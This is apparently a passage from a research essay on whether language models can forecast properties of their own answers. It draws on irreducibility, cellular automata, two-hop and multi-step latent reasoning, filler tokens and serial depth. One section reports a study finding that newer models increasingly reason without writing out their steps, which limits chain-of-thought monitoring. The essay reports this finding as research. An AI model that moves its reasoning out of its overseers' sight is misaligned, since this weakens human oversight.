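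Both results require an unusual form of decoding, in which the model reads from the start of a string that can grow without limit and the software adds the model's output to the end. This process is also very slow. In the 2024 construction, moving the simulated machine one position to the left on a string of n symbols takes 2n calls to the model, and moving it one position to the right usually takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. For a string of 100 symbols, that is 200 calls to move left and 980,400 to move right.

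If a language model has unlimited memory, some questions about its output can't be answered by any general method. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, so no forecaster can decide for every prompt whether one of these simulations will stop. A service that cuts off answers at a maximum length avoids this problem, since running the model to the limit shows whether it stops by then.

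Universality doesn't make typical output hard to forecast. A desktop computer is universal too, but it's easy to predict what it will show when someone opens a calendar. The untrained models are universal before they have learned any English, so we can't infer from universality how predictable a trained model's stories or emails are.

### Coarse-grained forecasts

A process with no shortcut to its exact state may still have a shortcut to a less detailed description of that state. In 2004, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such descriptions of cellular automata by replacing blocks of several cells with single cells and searching for a simpler rule that the new cells follow. Zwirn reports that some apparently irreducible automata had predictable large-scale properties once the small-scale detail was discarded.

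Rule 146, for example, sets a cell to 1 only if the cell and its two neighbours form the pattern 111, 100 or 001. Suppose we divide the row into blocks of three cells and replace each block with 1 if it is 111 and with 0 otherwise. Three neighbouring cells can all become 1 only if they and the cells on either side were all 1 one step earlier. For a block to be 111, all nine cells in that block and its two neighbouring blocks must therefore have been 1 three steps earlier. So the row of blocks follows a simple rule in which, every three steps, a block stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1.

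This gives a shortcut for any number of steps. After 3t steps, a block is 111 exactly if it and the t blocks on each side of it were all 111 at the start, which a single AND gate can check. But the coarse row doesn't distinguish between the seven other patterns a block can have, so we can't use it to predict what happens in the irregular parts of the row.

Other automata may have no useful description of this kind. According to Zwirn, Rule 30 seems impossible to simplify this way. Zenil and colleagues add that a large-scale pattern seen in some runs may not hold for every starting row and any number of steps. The reasoning above covers all cases for Rule 146, but nobody can usually give such a proof for a language model.

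Some properties of an answer can be easy to forecast even when others are hard. If a model is asked to write out 50 rows of Rule 110 with 100 cells each, it can forecast the length of its answer because the prompt sets the number of cells at 5,000. It may still fail to forecast the last token, because the last cell may depend on everything before it.

However, a coarse-grained property can still be hard to forecast. Suppose a prompt tells the model to work out a distant cell of Rule 110, then write a happy story if the cell is 1 and a sad one if it is 0. The story's mood reflects almost none of the text's detail, but forecasting it is as hard as forecasting the cell.

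## Does irreducibility explain where the forecasts fail?

A prompt that makes a story's mood depend on a distant cell of Rule 110 is designed to make forecasting fail. Most of the forecasts that failed in the experiments were about ordinary prompts, and at least five explanations could account for those failures.

| Explanation | What researchers should then observe |
|---|---|
| No shortcut exists | Every forecaster that takes far fewer serial steps than the answer fails, whatever its training |
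| A shortcut exists, but the model has not learned it | Better training makes the forecasts succeed without adding serial steps |
| Sampling makes the outcome random | Repeated answers to the same prompt differ, and greedy decoding removes the failure |
| The model has the information but cannot report it | A probe succeeds where the self-report fails |
| The model describes a generic AI system | Its forecasts fit other models as well as they fit its own behaviour |

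Several of these explanations can be true at once. A length forecast can be wrong partly because the model samples its answers and partly because it can't put into words what its hidden states contain. Binder and colleagues suggest that one forward pass can't simulate a long answer. That fits both of the top two rows, since one pass may be too short for any method or only for the methods the model has learned.

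### What a success or a failure proves

If a forecaster predicts a property of the answer in far fewer serial steps than writing the answer takes, it refutes irreducibility for that property on those prompts, to the extent that its forecasts are correct. The prompts must be new to the forecaster, because otherwise it may have stored the answers. The forecaster can be the model itself, a probe or a separate text classifier, since irreducibility would rule out all of them.

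Suppose a property has two equally common values and a forecaster is right 75% of the time. It may always be right on half of the prompts and guess on the rest, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A shortcut would then exist for the first half but might not exist for the rest.

Failure alone never proves irreducibility, because a better forecaster may exist. Research on a path-finding puzzle called a star graph shows that failure can be misleading. Several branches of equal length lead away from a central node, and the model has to name the first node on the branch that ends at a given target. Nothing near the centre distinguishes the branches, so the model has to trace the connections between the target and the centre. An earlier study reported that transformers trained to predict the next token failed completely. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained a small transformer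 the same way and found that it learned to look three steps ahead. They also cite work in which small models trained on a mix of easy and hard puzzles got near-perfect results at 15 steps or more.

### Six properties compared

| Property | Best cheap forecast | Likeliest reason for the remaining failures |
|---|---|---|
| First word | Trained self-reports, up to 67% correct | Trouble reporting, since one pass produces the word |
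| Third word | None above the baseline in the main self-report experiment | Undecided between a missing shortcut and an unlearned one |
| Length | Probes, which close 57% to 69% of the gap to the noise floor on one set of maths problems | Mostly sampling; for self-reports, also trouble reporting |
| Story character | Probes that pick one of four animals better than chance | Undecided |
| Final answer after reasoning | Probes, near perfect on some questions and at chance on parity | For parity, an unlearned shortcut |
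| Behaviour rates | The average behaviour of other models | For self-reports, a generic picture of AI systems |

None of the six properties gives good evidence of irreducibility. Parity even has a known constant-depth shortcut.

Sampling can't be the main reason forecasts of the third word fail, because the answers came from greedy decoding. If each word is one token, a 64-layer model runs 3 × 64 = 192 layers in series to write its third word, but only 64 to forecast it. That may be too few for an exact simulation. But the next words of ordinary prose don't usually depend on a long chain of exact steps, and hidden states already contain some information about the next few tokens. Training a larger predictor only to name the third word would help to show whether the forecasts fail because of too few layers or for another reason.

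For the story character, the self-report evidence comes from a different task than the probe evidence. A probe trained on characters' full names could show whether the hidden states contain the name before the story begins. If the probe failed, the name might still be easy to forecast by some other method.

### How many steps fit into one pass?

Irreducibility matters in practice only when a forecast needs more serial steps than one forward pass provides. In the experiments below, a step is one move in an argument, such as recalling a fact or following a link, and may take several layers.

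Models can fail even when a task takes only two steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question about a birth year. To answer, a model has to follow one link and then look up one year. Guessing is right a third of the time. Among the models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, only the transformers beat guessing, with about 50% accuracy. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

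Larger models combine steps more reliably. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured how often a model fails a two-step problem even though it can do each step separately. The rate fell from 72% for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% for the 405 billion model, but it did not improve between 70 and 405 billion. Forecasting the second letter of an answer is a two-step problem of the same kind.

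The source of the facts also matters. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers taught invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the intermediate step, but they could succeed when one was natural.

According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), many two-step failures occur because the model completes the first step in too late a layer. Researchers can correct some of them by copying the hidden state from a later layer back to an earlier one and rerunning the layers that follow. In one study, this corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. In those cases, the model had the intermediate result but too few layers left to use it. The same delay could cause errors when a model forecasts a second letter.

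#### Longer chains

In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy falls as a chain of function calls gets longer. Their prompts define short functions, each of which calls another and adds 1, 2 or 3. For example, lamp(x) is x + 2, door(x) is lamp(x) + 3 and bell(x) is door(x) + 1, so bell(4) is 10. The models could write at most eight tokens, and only the first number counted as the answer. Comment lines kept the prompts the same length for every chain.

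Eleven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters were right 88% to 100% of the time with one function. No model exceeded 52% with four functions or 15% with eight. Only Qwen2.5 32B reached 80% on chains of three functions. Three models reached 80% with up to two functions, and the other seven did so with only one, including Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers.

When a program asked for one function at a time and inserted each result into the next prompt, eight of the models got between 43% and 99% right on chains of eight functions, so they could do the individual steps. The three OLMo-2 models stayed at 4% to 6%.

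A chain like this can be computed in far fewer serial steps than one per function. Since bell adds 1 to door and door adds 3 to lamp, bell adds 4 to lamp. One can combine all neighbouring pairs in this way at once, then combine the results, so each round doubles the length of chain covered. Three rounds are enough for eight functions and five for 24. The models' failures on these chains are therefore better evidence that they haven't learned the shortcut than that no shortcut exists.

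Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on a task with nested brackets. The depth of nesting the models could handle depended on their training data. Models trained on nesting up to depth 2 could handle depth 2, and models trained up to depth 8 could handle depths of 9 to 12. Whether they had 2 or 12 layers made no systematic difference, although the number of layers might have set the limit on this task.

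On star graphs, *The Depth Ceiling* reports the following limits for answers without written steps:

| Model | Training or examples | Steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | A few examples in the prompt | 7 |

These numbers rest on a lenient criterion, because a model passes at a given depth if it does clearly better than guessing for at least one number of branches. Models trained on five-step puzzles could also solve some with eight steps, yet models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never rose above chance. Models could therefore carry out a longer search than they could discover when trained only on whether their final answers were right. On puzzles just beyond their reach, the fine-tuned models mostly named a node on the correct branch other than its first node,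 which suggests that they worked back from the target but stopped partway. When training let them write out the search, models learned to solve 20-step puzzles within 20 updates.

Accuracy can drop much more sharply when a model really does have too few steps. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) used a network that runs the same layers repeatedly and lets information cross at most one link of a graph per repetition. With one repetition too few, the network's accuracy on whether a path existed fell to chance. The researchers imposed the one-link limit, whereas an ordinary transformer can combine links in parallel. On another of their tasks, which did not have this limit, accuracy declined gradually.

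### Do meaningless tokens help?

Researchers can also give a model extra positions to compute in, without having it write any reasoning, by inserting filler tokens such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. This did not help older commercial models, but it helps some recent ones. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) compared accuracy with and without filler in two large open models.

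| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a recalled fact | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Recall a name and give one of its letters | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a small system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The letter task closely resembles forecasting the second letter of an answer, so filler dots might help there too. The dots only work if they come after the question, because a token can't draw on text that comes later.

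Brauer and colleagues could read intermediate results from the hidden states at the dots. When the task was to add two facts, the first fact appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were usually there but the sum was missing. To test whether the model uses these states, the researchers replaced the states at 100 dots with those from a question about a different fact. The model then gave the other question's answer in 13% of cases.

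The gains from filler depend heavily on its content and on the task. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B. None helped with multi-step arithmetic, which the model almost always got wrong with or without filler. On four-digit multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points from 90.6%, while lists of animals or fruits reduced it to almost zero. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), simple characters such as spaces and dashes raised multiple-choice scores by up to 12 points, mainly in smaller models, but more than 64 padding tokens severely harmed most models' performance.

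Filler tokens, such as dots, let a model do more computation in parallel, but they do not add serial steps. Information can pass from the question to a dot and from the dot to the answer, but each transfer moves it up at least one layer, so the longest chain of computations still has no more steps than the model has layers. Written reasoning does add serial steps, because the model feeds an intermediate result back into its first layer as a new token, whereas a dot carries no result back. On the equations, Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values at the dots appeared across the layers in the same order as in a single pass without filler. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

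If dots improve a forecast, irreducibility did not cause the earlier failure, because the model computed the value without extra serial steps. If they don't, the forecast may need more serial steps or a method the model hasn't learned.

### The practical limit moves

An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that models' ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from text. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers examined models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without recording the intermediate steps in detail. The researchers attribute this partly to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation.

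Better training should therefore extend what a model can forecast in practice. A better-trained model can complete the first step in an earlier layer, recall facts that a weaker one has to derive, and learn shortcuts such as combining functions in pairs. A failed forecast by GPT-4o in 2024 is thus weak evidence about what a model can forecast in late 2026.

A new architecture can move the limit as well. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that models can think for longer before they generate each token of their reasoning. Suppose a model has L layers and runs all of them R times for every token. An answer of T tokens then takes

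T × R × L

layers in series, and a forecast made in one pass takes R × L. Doubling R doubles the steps available to the forecast, but it also doubles the steps that go into the answer. The answer still takes T times as many.

Better training does not change this ratio, and the theoretical argument about TC0 and P applies to any parameter values. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) concludes that no training method can compress the reasoning for a serial task into a few tokens or a few unwritten steps. Models trained to stop writing a chain of thought have the same limit as other models that answer in one pass. The limit does depend on the network's design. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* calculates upper bounds on the serial depth of Google's Gemma 3 models and finds that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token,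 probably have less serial depth than dense models, which use all of them.

The theoretical limit would change only if the number of repetitions R could grow with the difficulty of the prompt, because a single pass would then no longer have a fixed depth. But the pass would also be much less of a shortcut, since the forecaster would do more of the work a forecast should avoid as prompts got harder.

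### Prediction without simulation

In the public discussion of Binder and colleagues' experiment, a critic objected that good self-knowledge should not require simulation. For example, someone who dislikes violent films can predict that they would give a slasher film a bad review without writing the review. The critic argued that a model with a high-level picture of itself should be able to make similar predictions, and proposed forecasts about long answers as a better test of introspection. The critic added that this high-level reasoning should be even easier for a model that can simulate itself in detail.

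If the objection is right, the length of an answer is a poor explanation for a failed forecast. The sentiment of a review may depend on a single preference, however many tokens the review has. The argument holds for properties like sentiment, where many different texts give the same result.

It doesn't work for properties that lack such a regularity. A dislike of violence predicts the verdict on a slasher film, but it doesn't predict the third word of the review or a detective's name. It may not even predict the verdict on a violent film with a brilliant script. The coarse description of Rule 146 has the same limitation.

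To simulate itself, a model only needs to run its usual process. It doesn't need to consult a description of itself, which is what the critic assumes in the second point. Similarly, a person can find out what they would say next by starting the sentence in their head, even if they have no idea how often they interrupt people.

One of the experimenters also doubted that knowledge of such traits would amount to introspection. A tendency to dislike violent films is a pattern in behaviour, so another model given the same reviews could learn it. This helps forecasting, because an outside predictor can find coarse regularities in past answers even if the model has no useful representation of itself.

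### A test with two automata

A forecast could fail because no shortcut exists or because the model hasn't learned one that does. To tell which, researchers could compare two tasks that look the same but differ in whether a shortcut is known, such as Rule 90 and Rule 110.

The model receives a row of 201 random cells and a table of the eight patterns for one of the rules. For the object-level prompt, it must write out the next n rows and then the value of the middle cell. For the hypothetical question, it must reply with only 0 or 1 to forecast that last value. Because n is at most 100, the ends of the row can't affect the middle cell. Under either rule, the object-level answer has 201 × n cells plus the final value, and the prompt is equally long for every n. The researchers plot forecast accuracy against n, with one curve for each rule.

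A fair comparison needs a few precautions:

- The model must write out the rows correctly under both rules. If it makes mistakes, the forecasts are partly about those mistakes.
- The model answers with greedy decoding.
- The researchers choose starting rows for which the middle cell ends as 1 half of the time, so that guessing scores 50% under either rule.
- The model gets the same amount of forecasting practice on both rules, starting with small n, because star graphs showed how much easy examples can matter.

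Under Rule 90, the middle cell after n steps depends on 2ˢ starting cells, where s is the number of ones in the binary form of n. At n = 64, which is 1000000 in binary, only two cells matter, one 64 places to the left and one 64 places to the right. At n = 63, which is 111111, 64 cells matter, and changing any one of them changes the result. Transformers have trouble learning functions that are this sensitive to their input. The curve for Rule 90 could therefore be high at 64 and low at 63, so the researchers should plot values of n with few and many relevant cells separately.

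Irreducibility predicts that forecasts for Rule 90 will stay accurate as n grows, while those for Rule 110 will fall to 50%. Accurate forecasts for Rule 90 would show that the model understands the question, can report a forecast and can learn a shortcut when there is one. Rule 110 could still have a hidden shortcut, but its P-completeness is an independent reason to doubt that.

If the forecasts fail for both Rule 90 and Rule 110, the test shows only that the model didn't learn Rule 90's shortcut. Irreducibility can't explain the failure on Rule 90, because that rule has a shortcut. Whatever caused that failure could also have caused the one on Rule 110, so the Rule 110 failure wouldn't be evidence that irreducibility limits the forecasts.

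If both succeed, n is too small. The lookup scheme described earlier could cover 256 steps with 64 layers, well beyond the range of this test. A small transformer with eight layers would cover only 32 steps, so it is a better subject than a large commercial model.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues carry out half of this design with their nested functions. They plot accuracy against the number of steps with prompts of equal length, but they have no matching task without a known shortcut. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the full comparison. In its benchmark, StateBench, a model must give the final values of several variables after a long series of changes. In one version, some of the changes swap two variables. In another, the researchers replace each swap with an addition to a variable, without altering the number of variables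 or the positions of the changes. A constant-depth circuit can add up all the changes to a variable at once, but no such circuit exists for the swaps if TC0 and NC1 are different.

The researchers trained small transformers on series of 8 to 256 changes. With additions, the transformers failed only on series longer than those in training. With swaps, they did not fully learn even the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a type of network that updates a stored state after each token, learned both versions at those lengths. These results are consistent with the lack of a constant-depth shortcut causing the difficulty, but they don't prove it, because a transformer with enough layers could combine 256 swaps in pairs over eight rounds. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found that language models trained on such rearrangements consistently learn one of two mechanisms, so training may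 miss other methods.

Four leading models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models) did well on simpler tasks in which each change sets a variable to a stated value. On both the addition and swap versions, their accuracy fell to chance when the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The paper does not report whether these models could reason before answering, so the results don't establish a limit on what a model can compute in one pass. They aren't evidence of irreducibility either, because the models also failed on additions, which have a shortcut.
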